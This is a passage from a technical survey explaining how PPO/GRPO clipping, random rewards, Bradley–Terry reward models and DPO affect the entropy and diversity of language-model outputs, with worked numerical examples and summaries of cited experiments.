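Real runs stop well short of the optimum, and none makes one output e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as another. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory mainly concerns the final solution. The published version of their paper, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, states that the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". This is true of the optimum, but a run that stops early may keep much more of the reference model's variety than the optimum would when rewards are unequal, and less when they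 are equal.

The equations also treat outputs as separate items, each with its own logit. A language model computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, so an update that makes one sonnet more likely also affects similar sonnets, and perhaps the model's letters and recipes. Huang and colleagues found that such interactions kept their modified penalty from working perfectly. An analysis of one prompt at a time cannot predict whether answers to different prompts will come to sound alike. The derivations also leave out clipping, which changes the update in both PPO and GRPO.

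## Clipping in PPO and GRPO: its assumptions and its effect on diversity

The basic policy gradient averages over outputs from the current policy, so it needs new samples for every update. Sampling long outputs is slow, so PPO and GRPO can make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy that generated the samples, π_old, differs from the policy being trained, π_θ. Clipping is a rule for keeping the two close enough that the old samples remain useful. Developers adopted it for stability, but with the usual settings it also lowers a language model's entropy, even when the rewards are random.

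The program replaces the old policy π_old with the current policy each time it draws a new batch. The reference model is a separate model that normally stays fixed.

### The clipped objective

For the token y_t at position t of an output, the probability ratio is

w_t = π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_<t is the text before the token. If training has raised the token's probability from 0.10 to 0.13, the ratio is 1.3. The token is now 1.3 times as likely as when the program sampled it, so it should count 1.3 times as much in an average over the current policy. Multiplying its advantage by the ratio makes this correction, a technique called importance sampling. The gradient of w_t · A_t is w_t · A_t · ∇log π_θ, which is the basic update with the ratio as a weight.

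On its own, this product rewards the optimiser for raising the ratio of a good token without end. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), who introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore replaced it with

L = E[ min( w_t · A_t , clip(w_t, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A_t ) ]

The clip function leaves a ratio alone if it lies between the two limits and otherwise moves it to the nearer one. Schulman and colleagues used the same ε on both sides and suggested 0.2, which puts the limits at 0.8 and 1.2. The minimum then picks the lower of the clipped and unclipped values. Six cases show the effect:

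| | Ratio 0.7 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage +1 | min(0.7, 0.8) = 0.7; gradient active | 1.0; gradient active | min(1.3, 1.2) = 1.2; gradient zero |
| Advantage −1 | min(−0.7, −0.8) = −0.8; gradient zero | −1.0; gradient active | min(−1.3, −1.2) = −1.3; gradient active |

Clipping sets a token's gradient to zero if the token has a positive advantage and its probability ratio has risen above the upper limit, or if it has a negative advantage and its ratio has fallen below the lower limit. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) call the first case clip-high and the second clip-low in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. A token whose ratio has moved the wrong way, such as one with a positive advantage whose ratio has dropped to 0.7, keeps its gradient, so training can correct the mistake.

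The clipping limit of 0.2 comes from tests on simulated robots. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven control tasks, with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. A limit of 0.2 averaged 0.82, against 0.76 for 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy did far worse than a random one. These policies were small networks that chose continuous movements, so the results are weak evidence that equal limits of 0.2 suit a model that chooses among 150,000 tokens.

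### Where the advantage comes from

PPO's value model V predicts the reward still to come from the text so far. If r_t is the reward at token t and s_t is the text before it, the token changes the forecast by

δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

and the advantage adds up this change and the later ones with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

The constants γ and λ lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, only the immediate change counts. With both at 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving the actual reward minus V(s_t). Suppose the value model assigns a half-written solution a 0.4 probability of success, which rises to 0.7 when the next token introduces a sound method. That token has a δ of 0.3, so PPO can give it more credit than the tokens around it. But *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, points out that the reward usually arrives only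 at the last token, making it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every position.

GRPO, which has no value model, samples a group of G outputs for one prompt, gives them rewards R_1 to R_G, and sets

A_i = ( R_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token of output i gets this same advantage. The full objective is

J_GRPO = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t { min( w_it · A_i , clip(w_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · KL_it } ]

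where |y_i| is the length of output i in tokens. In a group of 16 with one correct answer, the correct one has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one −0.26. With eight correct answers, the advantages are 1 and −1. With 15, each correct answer gets only 0.26 and the single wrong one −3.87. A rare success therefore gets a strong push, but a correct answer by a rare method gets no more than one by a common method.

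In PPO, developers usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO instead keeps the penalty as a separate term, estimated at each token as k − log k − 1, where k is π_ref/π_θ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that this term lacks the importance weighting required when samples come from an older policy. GRPO therefore stops following the exact gradient of the intended penalty after the first update on a batch.

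### A limit on the gradient, not on the ratio

At the first update after fresh sampling, π_θ and π_old are the same policy, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. Clipping can therefore affect a GRPO run only if the run makes more than one update per batch. *DeepSeekMath* made only one, so clipping had no effect, and its 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, made 16 updates per batch, so clipping could act in 15 of them.

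A ratio can pass the limit despite clipping. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 and the first update raises its logit by 1. Its probability becomes 0.73 and its ratio 1.46. Clipping removes the token's gradient only after this update, and the clipped term then has no gradient to pull the ratio back. Updates for other tokens can push the ratio further, because all the probabilities depend on the same parameters. The optimiser's momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into each new one, can do the same.

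The limits also reset with each batch, so a token whose probability rises by 20% per batch becomes about six times as likely after ten batches. Clipping slows changes to the policy but, unlike a KL penalty, does not keep it close to a fixed reference policy.

### Old samples and single-token ratios

The clipped objective relies on samples from a policy close to the current one. The ratio w_t corrects for the change in one token's probability but not for the change in the probability of the text before it. If training has made an opening rare, the batch still contains as many outputs with that opening as before, and the weights on their later tokens are not reduced to account for its lower probability. The error is negligible just after sampling and grows with each update.

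The objective also uses each token's ratio to measure how far the output has moved, but the ratio for a whole output is the product of its token ratios. If all 200 tokens of an answer become 1% more likely, every ratio is 1.01, well within the clipping limits, but the whole answer becomes 7.3 times as likely. For an answer of 20,480 tokens, the maximum length in the DAPO experiments, a rise of 0.1% per token multiplies its probability by almost 800 million. Token-level clipping can therefore allow a large shift in probability between whole answers while blocking a small change in the probability of one rare word.

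One alternative is to clip a single ratio per output. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, so clipping either keeps or removes a whole answer's gradient. The mean can stay close to 1 even when the probability of a long answer has changed a lot. It is only 1.01 for the 200-token answer above, whose probability has risen about sevenfold. Limits of 0.8 and 1.2 would therefore rarely apply, and GSPO needs much narrower ones.

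Zhang and colleagues use truncated importance sampling, which caps the weight on a sample instead of deleting its gradient. For example, a good token whose ratio has reached 1.5 might count as if the ratio were 1.2. With this change and a corrected KL term, their method was up to 6 percentage points more accurate than DAPO on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. This gain doesn't imply that the answers were more varied.

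### Why equal limits are not neutral

Equal limits on the ratio allow very different changes in probability:

| Probability under π_old | Downward gradient stops at | Upward gradient stops at (ε_high = 0.2) | Upward gradient stops at (ε_high = 0.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | never | never |

With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage loses its gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 would need a probability of 1.08, so it can never reach the limit and keeps its gradient through every update from the batch. The same is true of every token that starts above 0.833.

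Rare tokens also reach the limit sooner. When an update reinforces a sampled token, its logit rises in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The logit therefore rises about ten times as much at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.9, and the rare token can reach the limit in one step. *DAPO* reports that the tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

Suppose that a token with a probability of 0.01 starts a better line of reasoning, and that its probability rises to the clipping limit with each new batch. The token needs 22 batches to pass a probability of 0.5 with an upper limit of 1.2, and 16 with a limit of 1.28. In practice it takes longer, because such an unlikely token usually doesn't appear in a given batch, and it earns no reward unless it is sampled.

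Even for a single token, the limits are not symmetric. A token whose probability rises to the upper limit and then falls to the lower one ends at 1.2 × 0.8, or 96% of its starting value. To cancel a fall to 0.8, the probability would have to rise by a factor of 1.25.

### What clipping does to entropy

Park and colleagues worked out how much each side of the rule changes the entropy at one position in a text. Let H be the entropy there, and let s(a) = −log π(a) − H measure how much more surprising token a is than the average token. For an idealised update called the natural policy gradient, the change in entropy over a small step is proportional to

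E[ A · s ] + p_low · E[ max(−A, 0) · s | low ] − p_high · E[ max(A, 0) · s | high ]

p_low is the chance that a token drawn from the current policy has a ratio below the lower limit, and "low" restricts the average to such tokens; p_high and "high" are the equivalents for ratios above the upper limit. The first term is the effect of the reward without clipping, which is negative when the tokens the model usually chooses receive the better rewards. The second term is the effect of clip-low, which cancels updates that would lower a token's probability. If the affected tokens are more surprising than average, entropy is higher than it would be without clip-low. The last term is the effect of clip-high, which cancels updates that would raise a token's probability and so lowers entropy if those updates would have gone to surprising tokens.

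Random rewards isolate the clipping terms. If the advantage is independent of the output and symmetric around zero, the first term is zero, and any systematic first-order change in entropy comes from clipping. Whether entropy rises or falls then depends on whether the clipped tokens are rarer than average.

At most positions, a language model gives one token nearly all the probability. Suppose the top token has 95% and five others have 1% each. If an update lowers the top token to 93%, the others rise to 1.4% each. Their ratio of 1.4 is past the upper limit, so clipping stops this batch from further reinforcing any of them with a positive advantage. If the update instead raises the top token to 97%, the others fall to 0.6% each, and clip-low stops the batch from further penalising any with a negative advantage. The top token's ratio barely changes in either case. Clipping therefore acts almost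 entirely on the rare tokens, even when their probabilities changed only because the common token's did.

Park and colleagues prove the two directions for positions where the top token's probability is above a threshold, after an update on a single sample of that token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a small learning rate, the threshold is about 98.7%. When they measured Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the top token had at least 99% of the probability at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The proof therefore leaves out roughly a third of positions at the start, including those where the model is undecided, which matter most for diversity. To check the role of concentrated probability, they also gave random rewards to a model with untrained weights, whose probabilities were nearly uniform, and found that its entropy stayed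 roughly constant.

The rest of the evidence is experimental. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B with real rewards, Park and colleagues made a first update, copied the full training state, and then made the second update in four versions, with no clipping, only clip-low, only clip-high, and both. Clip-low raised average token entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and clip-high lowered it by about 0.0015. These changes are tiny, but they come from a single update with AdamW, the optimiser used in real runs, and the four versions differed only in clipping.

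Over full training runs with random rewards, a stronger clip-high lowered the entropy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and a stronger clip-low raised it. With both limits at 0.2, the effect of clip-high was larger, so entropy fell. Adding a KL penalty did not change this result.

Real rewards also lower entropy. With clip-low on and clip-high off, entropy rose when rewards were random but fell when they were real, although it fell less than it did with both on. Clipping is therefore not the only cause of entropy collapse.

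### Raising the upper limit

*DAPO* introduced the practical remedy before this analysis existed. It reports that when Qwen2.5-32B was trained with ordinary GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the sampled answers to some prompts became nearly identical. Raising the upper limit to 1.28, a change called Clip-Higher, kept entropy higher. The lower limit stayed at 0.8 because reducing it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero. The new limits also come closer to cancelling, since a full rise followed by a full fall multiplies a token's probability by 1.28 × 0.8, or about 1.02.

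Adding Clip-Higher to a system that already handled overlong answers better raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. Ordinary GRPO scored 30% and the complete DAPO system, with three further changes, scored 50%, so the raised limit accounts for a small part of the improvement. The team added the changes one after another, and Clip-Higher might have contributed a different amount if they had added it at another stage. Developers still build on the method, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes the unequal limits as a way to raise the probability of rare, exploratory tokens.

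The effect was larger in *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, without a KL penalty. With an ε_high of 0.2, entropy fell steadily and the model did poorly on the test problems. When the researchers raised it to 0.28, entropy began to rise and test accuracy improved greatly, and in preliminary runs 0.32 did even better. They then tried finishing a run with ε_high back at 0.2, in case the model needed variety only while exploring. This seemed to help slightly in mathematics but not in general.

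Park and colleagues went further and removed each limit altogether while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics. They averaged the results over four benchmarks and three training runs:

| Clipping | Pass@32 | Accuracy of a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 |
| No upper limit | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 |
| No lower limit | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |

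Without the upper limit, a single answer was no more likely to be correct, but 32 answers were more likely to include a correct one, as one would expect if the model had kept more variety. Most of the gain came from hard contest problems; on AIME 2024, pass@32 rose from 26% to 38%. The drop without the lower limit was within the variation between runs.

Removing clipping entirely is riskier. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on random rewards without clipping. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 11 points to 76.6%, but after about 150 steps the gradients exploded and performance collapsed.

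### The dispute over random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models trained in the same way gained little or got worse. The improvement with random rewards is surprising because, if a coin toss decides whether each answer earns 1 or 0, no policy is better than another and the true gradient is zero on average.

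The June 2025 version of the paper left the mechanism open. The February 2026 version attributes the effect to clipping, which favours whatever the model already tends to do. Here that was code reasoning, as Qwen2.5-Math often writes a Python program in the middle of a solution without running it. The share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90% during training with random rewards. The reward did not cause this loss of diversity, which happened to raise accuracy because answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it only 28.0%.

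However, the shift towards code cannot account for the whole gain. The two accuracies and the 65% share give the model's starting score of 49.4%. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, even a model that always used code would have reached only 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The other ten points must come from better answers within each kind, or from something unrelated to reasoning, such as putting answers in a format the checking program could read.

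In 2025 Oertell, Zhan and colleagues questioned whether the gain was dependable. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with four algorithms. Performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which follow the policy gradient without clipping. It changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, and while one GRPO run improved, another with a different random seed got worse. They also tested GRPO and the plain policy gradient without a language model, on a choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not. Their results support the idea that GRPO has a built-in bias towards outputs that are already likely, but not that this bias reliably makes a model better at mathematics.

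Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also questioned the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers, which differed from official or standardised results for the same models. If an unsuitable prompt lowers a model's starting score, training can appear to teach the model something when it has only restored its normal performance. Shao and colleagues themselves found Qwen2.5-Math-7B so sensitive to prompts that an irrelevant one sometimes raised its initial score.

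Chen and colleagues tested the clipping explanation by training the same model on random rewards with and without clipping. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy did not follow entropy. It often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, which is hard to explain if clipping causes the gains. Clipping also never acted on more than 0.2% of tokens. The researchers calculate that its contribution to the objective was at least 17 times smaller than that of the unclipped term, and conclude that it supplies no useful learning signal. This calculation is less convincing than the experiment, because the unclipped term is random noise that mostly cancels out. A much smaller bias from clipping could overtake it within a few hundred outputs if the bias always pushed in the same direction.

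The rise in entropy without clipping is consistent with a mathematical result about noisy updates. Chen and colleagues show that, for a choice between two options, random rewards without clipping lower entropy on average when the likelier option has a probability below about 82%, and raise it when the probability is higher. At this threshold, entropy stops being a concave function of the logit. At most positions in a text, the likeliest token's probability is above the threshold, so sampling noise alone would tend to spread probability more evenly across tokens.

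They attribute the accuracy gains to strong models losing less when rewards are random. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, correct rewards would give those answers a combined advantage of n(G − n)/G before scaling, and random rewards remove all of it on average. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. In both cases no useful signal remains on average, so the smaller loss can explain why strong models have steadier training curves, but not why they improve.

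Memorised test problems are another possible cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. To rule out leaked problems, *Reasoning or Memorization?* used newly generated arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards gave steady improvement. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the training data of the models Shao and colleagues used, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

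Chen and colleagues reply that a stronger Llama model also improved when trained with random rewards, while a small Qwen-Math model that may have been trained on the test problems did not. The small model's failure shows that memorising problems is not enough to produce a gain. The Llama model's success is weaker evidence that memorisation is unnecessary, because the researchers themselves report that both its starting model and its teacher model show signs of having been trained on MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of the gains as unresolved, since the studies differ in their prompts, clipping settings and models.

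Clipping's effect on entropy is less disputed. Park and colleagues found that training with clipping on random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, including families whose accuracy had not improved in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

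## Preference data, reward models and DPO: what they favour

Preference data, unlike random rewards, favour some outputs over others. If the people who compare outputs, or the models used in their place, tend to choose the more conventional one, or if the majority's choices outweigh everyone else's, even a perfect optimiser will pass that bias on to the policy.

### One score for each output

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that someone prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the earlier formula shortens to

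P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Developers train a reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ), where y⁺ is the preferred output and y⁻ the rejected one. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt would not change this average, since it depends only on the differences between scores.

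The model assumes that everyone judges outputs on the same scale. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the odds are 1.5 in each case, so the odds of A over C must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. Real groups don't have to behave this way. Suppose a third of annotators rank three poems A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit gives all three poems the same score, although every annotator has a clear favourite.

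A 60:40 split is also ambiguous. It may mean that everyone finds the choice hard, or that 60% of people always want A and 40% always want B. Both cases produce the same reward gap.

### Majorities and minorities

When several groups contribute comparisons, the reward model fits the average of their preferences, weighted by how many comparisons each group supplied. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower bound on how much a group loses when developers train a policy on this pooled reward instead of the group's own. The bound is higher when the group's preferences differ more from other people's and when the group makes up a smaller share of annotators. It is also proportional to 1/β², where β is the weight of the KL penalty, so a weaker penalty raises it.

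In a small test, GPT-2 was trained to write film reviews using comparisons from two simulated groups. The majority, 80% of annotators, wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while the other 20% wanted short reviews and didn't care about sentiment. The trained model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, even though a review can be both positive and short. The pooled data still contain a weak preference for short reviews. If two reviews differ only in length, the minority picks the shorter one and the majority splits evenly, so the shorter one wins 60% of the time, for a reward gap of 0.41. If they differ only in sentiment, the positive one wins 90% of the time, for a gap of 2.2. The reward therefore gives brevity about a fifth of the weight it gives positive sentiment.

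A larger test used GPT-4 to play annotators with two sets of preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two groups and counted how often it gave the higher score to the answer that each group preferred:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
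| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the harm to the minority occurs by the time the ratio reaches 2:1, so even a large minority can lose its influence. At 10:1 the reward model ranks answers for the minority less accurately than chance. After PPO training, the minority's win rate against the original model was 7 to 8 percentage points lower at 10:1 than at 1:1 in each of three pairs of groups. With 50 test prompts, that is a difference of about four answers per pair, though it was in the same direction in all three. Simulated annotators probably also follow their assigned tastes more consistently than people do.

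A policy can neglect a minority's preferences without mode collapse, since it could still produce many different answers that the majority likes. But when the groups want different kinds of answer, a policy that satisfies only one group will rarely produce the kind the other wants. How rarely depends on the KL penalty coefficient β, as the earlier analysis of preference collapse showed.

### Training on pairs without a reward model

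Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to reach the optimum of RLHF. They take the formula for the optimal policy π* and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

So any reward can be written in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. The sum Z(x) is still impossible to compute, but Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β · log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels:

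P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( β · log[ π*(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β · log[ π*(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

Everything on the right is now a probability that a language model can compute. DPO puts the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π* and adjusts it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Writing m for the margin, the whole expression inside σ, the loss is

L_DPO = −E[ log σ(m) ]

This is the loss of a reward model, except that the policy itself supplies the scores. Before training, π_θ equals π_ref, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then at β = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 · log 4, or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. The gradient shows what each update does:

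∇L_DPO = −β · E[ σ(−m) · ( ∇log π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻|x) ) ]

Each step raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The weight σ(−m) is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.12 when m reaches 2, so pairs the policy already orders correctly affect the update less. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate.

They also wrote that the KL constraint maintains diversity and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers. DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF, so it cannot protect diversity any better. At β = 0.1, for example, a 60% majority again multiplies the reference odds by 58.

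### Outputs that no pair contains

The derivation guarantees the same optimum only if the comparisons determine the odds between all the outputs the policy could produce. Real datasets contain only two or a handful of answers per prompt. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the DPO loss keeps the ratio of the two answers' probabilities close to the reference model's ratio, but does not keep either probability close to its reference value.

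If the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers 30% each and everything else 40%, a policy with 54%, 6% and 40% has the same DPO loss as one with 9%, 1% and 90%, because both favour the preferred answer over the rejected one by nine to one. The second policy has shifted probability from both answers to outputs that nobody compared. PPO trains on outputs sampled from the policy, so if the policy shifted in this way, the reward model would score those outputs and the KL penalty would increase, a check that DPO lacks.

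*Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that probability does move to outputs outside the dataset during training. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested an artificial problem with 20 prompts and 20 possible answers. They hid up to 40% of the combinations from training but saw no clear excess of probability on the hidden ones. They also prove that an answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability under DPO. This offers little protection in practice, because a language model's softmax never gives an answer exactly zero probability. Movement of probability outside the dataset could raise or lower diversity, depending on whether it spreads over many outputs or settles on one.

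Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference model. When developers use a public dataset instead, they can first train the reference model on the dataset's preferred answers, which makes those answers typical of the policy's outputs. This narrows the gap in coverage but makes the choice of preferred answers more important. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred answers largely limits what DPO can achieve, while the quality of the rejected answers often matters less. If all the preferred answers come from one strong model, the trained policy will probably acquire that model's habits along with its quality.

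### Preferences without dissent

Unanimous agreement among annotators causes a different failure. Under Bradley–Terry, if everyone prefers A to B, the reward gap r(A) − r(B) must be infinite, since σ reaches 1 only at infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then gives B zero probability whatever the weight β on the KL penalty, because no finite weight can offset an infinite reward gap.

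The labels for a pair can be unanimous even when people disagree about it. If 80% of people prefer A and three of them label the pair, all three choose A 51% of the time. With one label per pair, the recorded preference is always unanimous. The DPO loss for such a pair is 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, and it keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows. At β = 0.1, a margin of 5 means that training has multiplied the odds of A over B by e⁵⁰. If A and B were two equally good jokes, one annotator's mild preference would be enough to make the optimum give B zero probability.

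Real runs stop long before this, partly because the weight σ(−m) shrinks and partly because developers train for only a few passes over the data. Similar pairs with opposite labels also limit how far the network goes, because it has to fit them all. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF has an extra safeguard because its reward model underfits in practice. The reward model gives A a finite lead even when fitting the data exactly would require an infinite one, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

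Identity preference optimisation (IPO), an alternative to DPO, replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one. When one answer in a pair is always preferred, IPO's target is a change of 1/(2β) in the log-odds between the two answers. At β = 0.1 that is 5, so the target is reached once the odds have changed by a factor of about 148. The paper's experiments use small artificial problems. Like DPO, IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers.

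### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss falls whenever the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers grows, so training can reduce the loss while making the preferred answer less likely. If the two log-probabilities go from −10 and −12 to −14 and −20, the gap grows from 2 to 6, but the preferred answer becomes about 55 times less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

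To rule out complicated explanations, they trained models on one prompt at a time, with answers of a single token. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. The results are averages over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
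| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space; Yes |

In the third result, training a model to output No instead of Never made it output Yes. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network represents each word by a single number for how negative it is, with Yes at −2, No at 2 and Never at 3, and computes each word's logit by multiplying that number by an internal state. To raise No relative to Never, the update moves the state in the direction of their difference, 2 − 3 = −1. For a unit step, No's logit falls by 2 and Never's by 3, so No's logit rises relative to Never's, as intended. But the logit of Yes rises by 2. Because No and Never are so similar, subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction can favour their opposite.

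Real networks represent each token with thousands of numbers, but Razin and colleagues derived the same rule for them. For longer answers, they built a score from the network's internal representations of the two answers and used it to select groups of 512 pairs from two public datasets. The probability of the preferred answers fell further in groups whose paired answers were more alike by this score, and rose in the least similar groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

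Preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the training pairs. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop.

None of these experiments measured diversity, and displacement has no fixed effect on it. If probability moves from "Yes" to several other spellings of "yes", token entropy may rise while every answer still means the same thing. If it moves from a refusal to a new kind of answer, the outputs may become more varied but much worse.

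### Is the push against rejected answers too strong?

Ma and colleagues trace several of DPO's weaknesses to what they call gradient imbalance. Differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities gives

[ ∂L/∂π_θ(y⁺|x) ] / [ ∂L/∂π_θ(y⁻|x) ] = − π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_θ(y⁺|x)

If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.09 and the rejected one 0.01, the DPO loss is nine times as sensitive to a change in the rejected answer's probability as to the same change in the preferred answer's. This imbalance grows as training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. *InfoPO* (2025) adds that the gradient becomes extremely large as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, and that the preferred answer's probability can also fall when the two answers share tokens.

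However, training changes probabilities only indirectly, by adjusting the parameters that determine the logits. When an answer is rare, its probability barely responds to its logit, which cancels the large factor. In Ma and colleagues' own simplified model, a DPO update changes the two logits by equal and opposite amounts. The weight σ(−m) also goes to zero as the rejected answer disappears, so the push against that answer shrinks instead of growing. The formula is correct, but it is weak evidence that rejected answers dominate the training of a real network.

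Their remedy, Balanced-DPO, gives more weight to the more probable answer in each pair. On a safety dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 0.78 for helpfulness, compared with −0.69 with DPO, and had a lower harm score. Balanced-DPO's two weights sum to one, whereas DPO gives each answer a weight of one, so Balanced-DPO also halves the effective β when the answers are about equally probable. This may account for part of the gain. Ma and colleagues did not measure whether Balanced-DPO changed the diversity of the outputs.

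### A taste for familiar wording

So far the failures have come from fitting preferences badly or from averaging them. Preferences could also favour uniformity in themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They base the idea on psychological research, including the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have met before. As a measure of how typical a text is, they use the probability that a base model gives it:

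r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + noise

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α the strength of the bias. Inserting this reward in the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y)/β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

The bias then raises the reference odds between two equally good answers to the power γ, so odds of two to one become four to one at γ = 2 and 32 to one at γ = 5.

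The power applies to each text separately, so it also penalises ideas that people can express in many ways. Suppose one joke has a single stock wording with a probability of 0.3, while another has 30 wordings with a probability of 0.01 each. The reference model produces both jokes equally often. At γ = 2, the stock joke becomes 30 times as common as the other.

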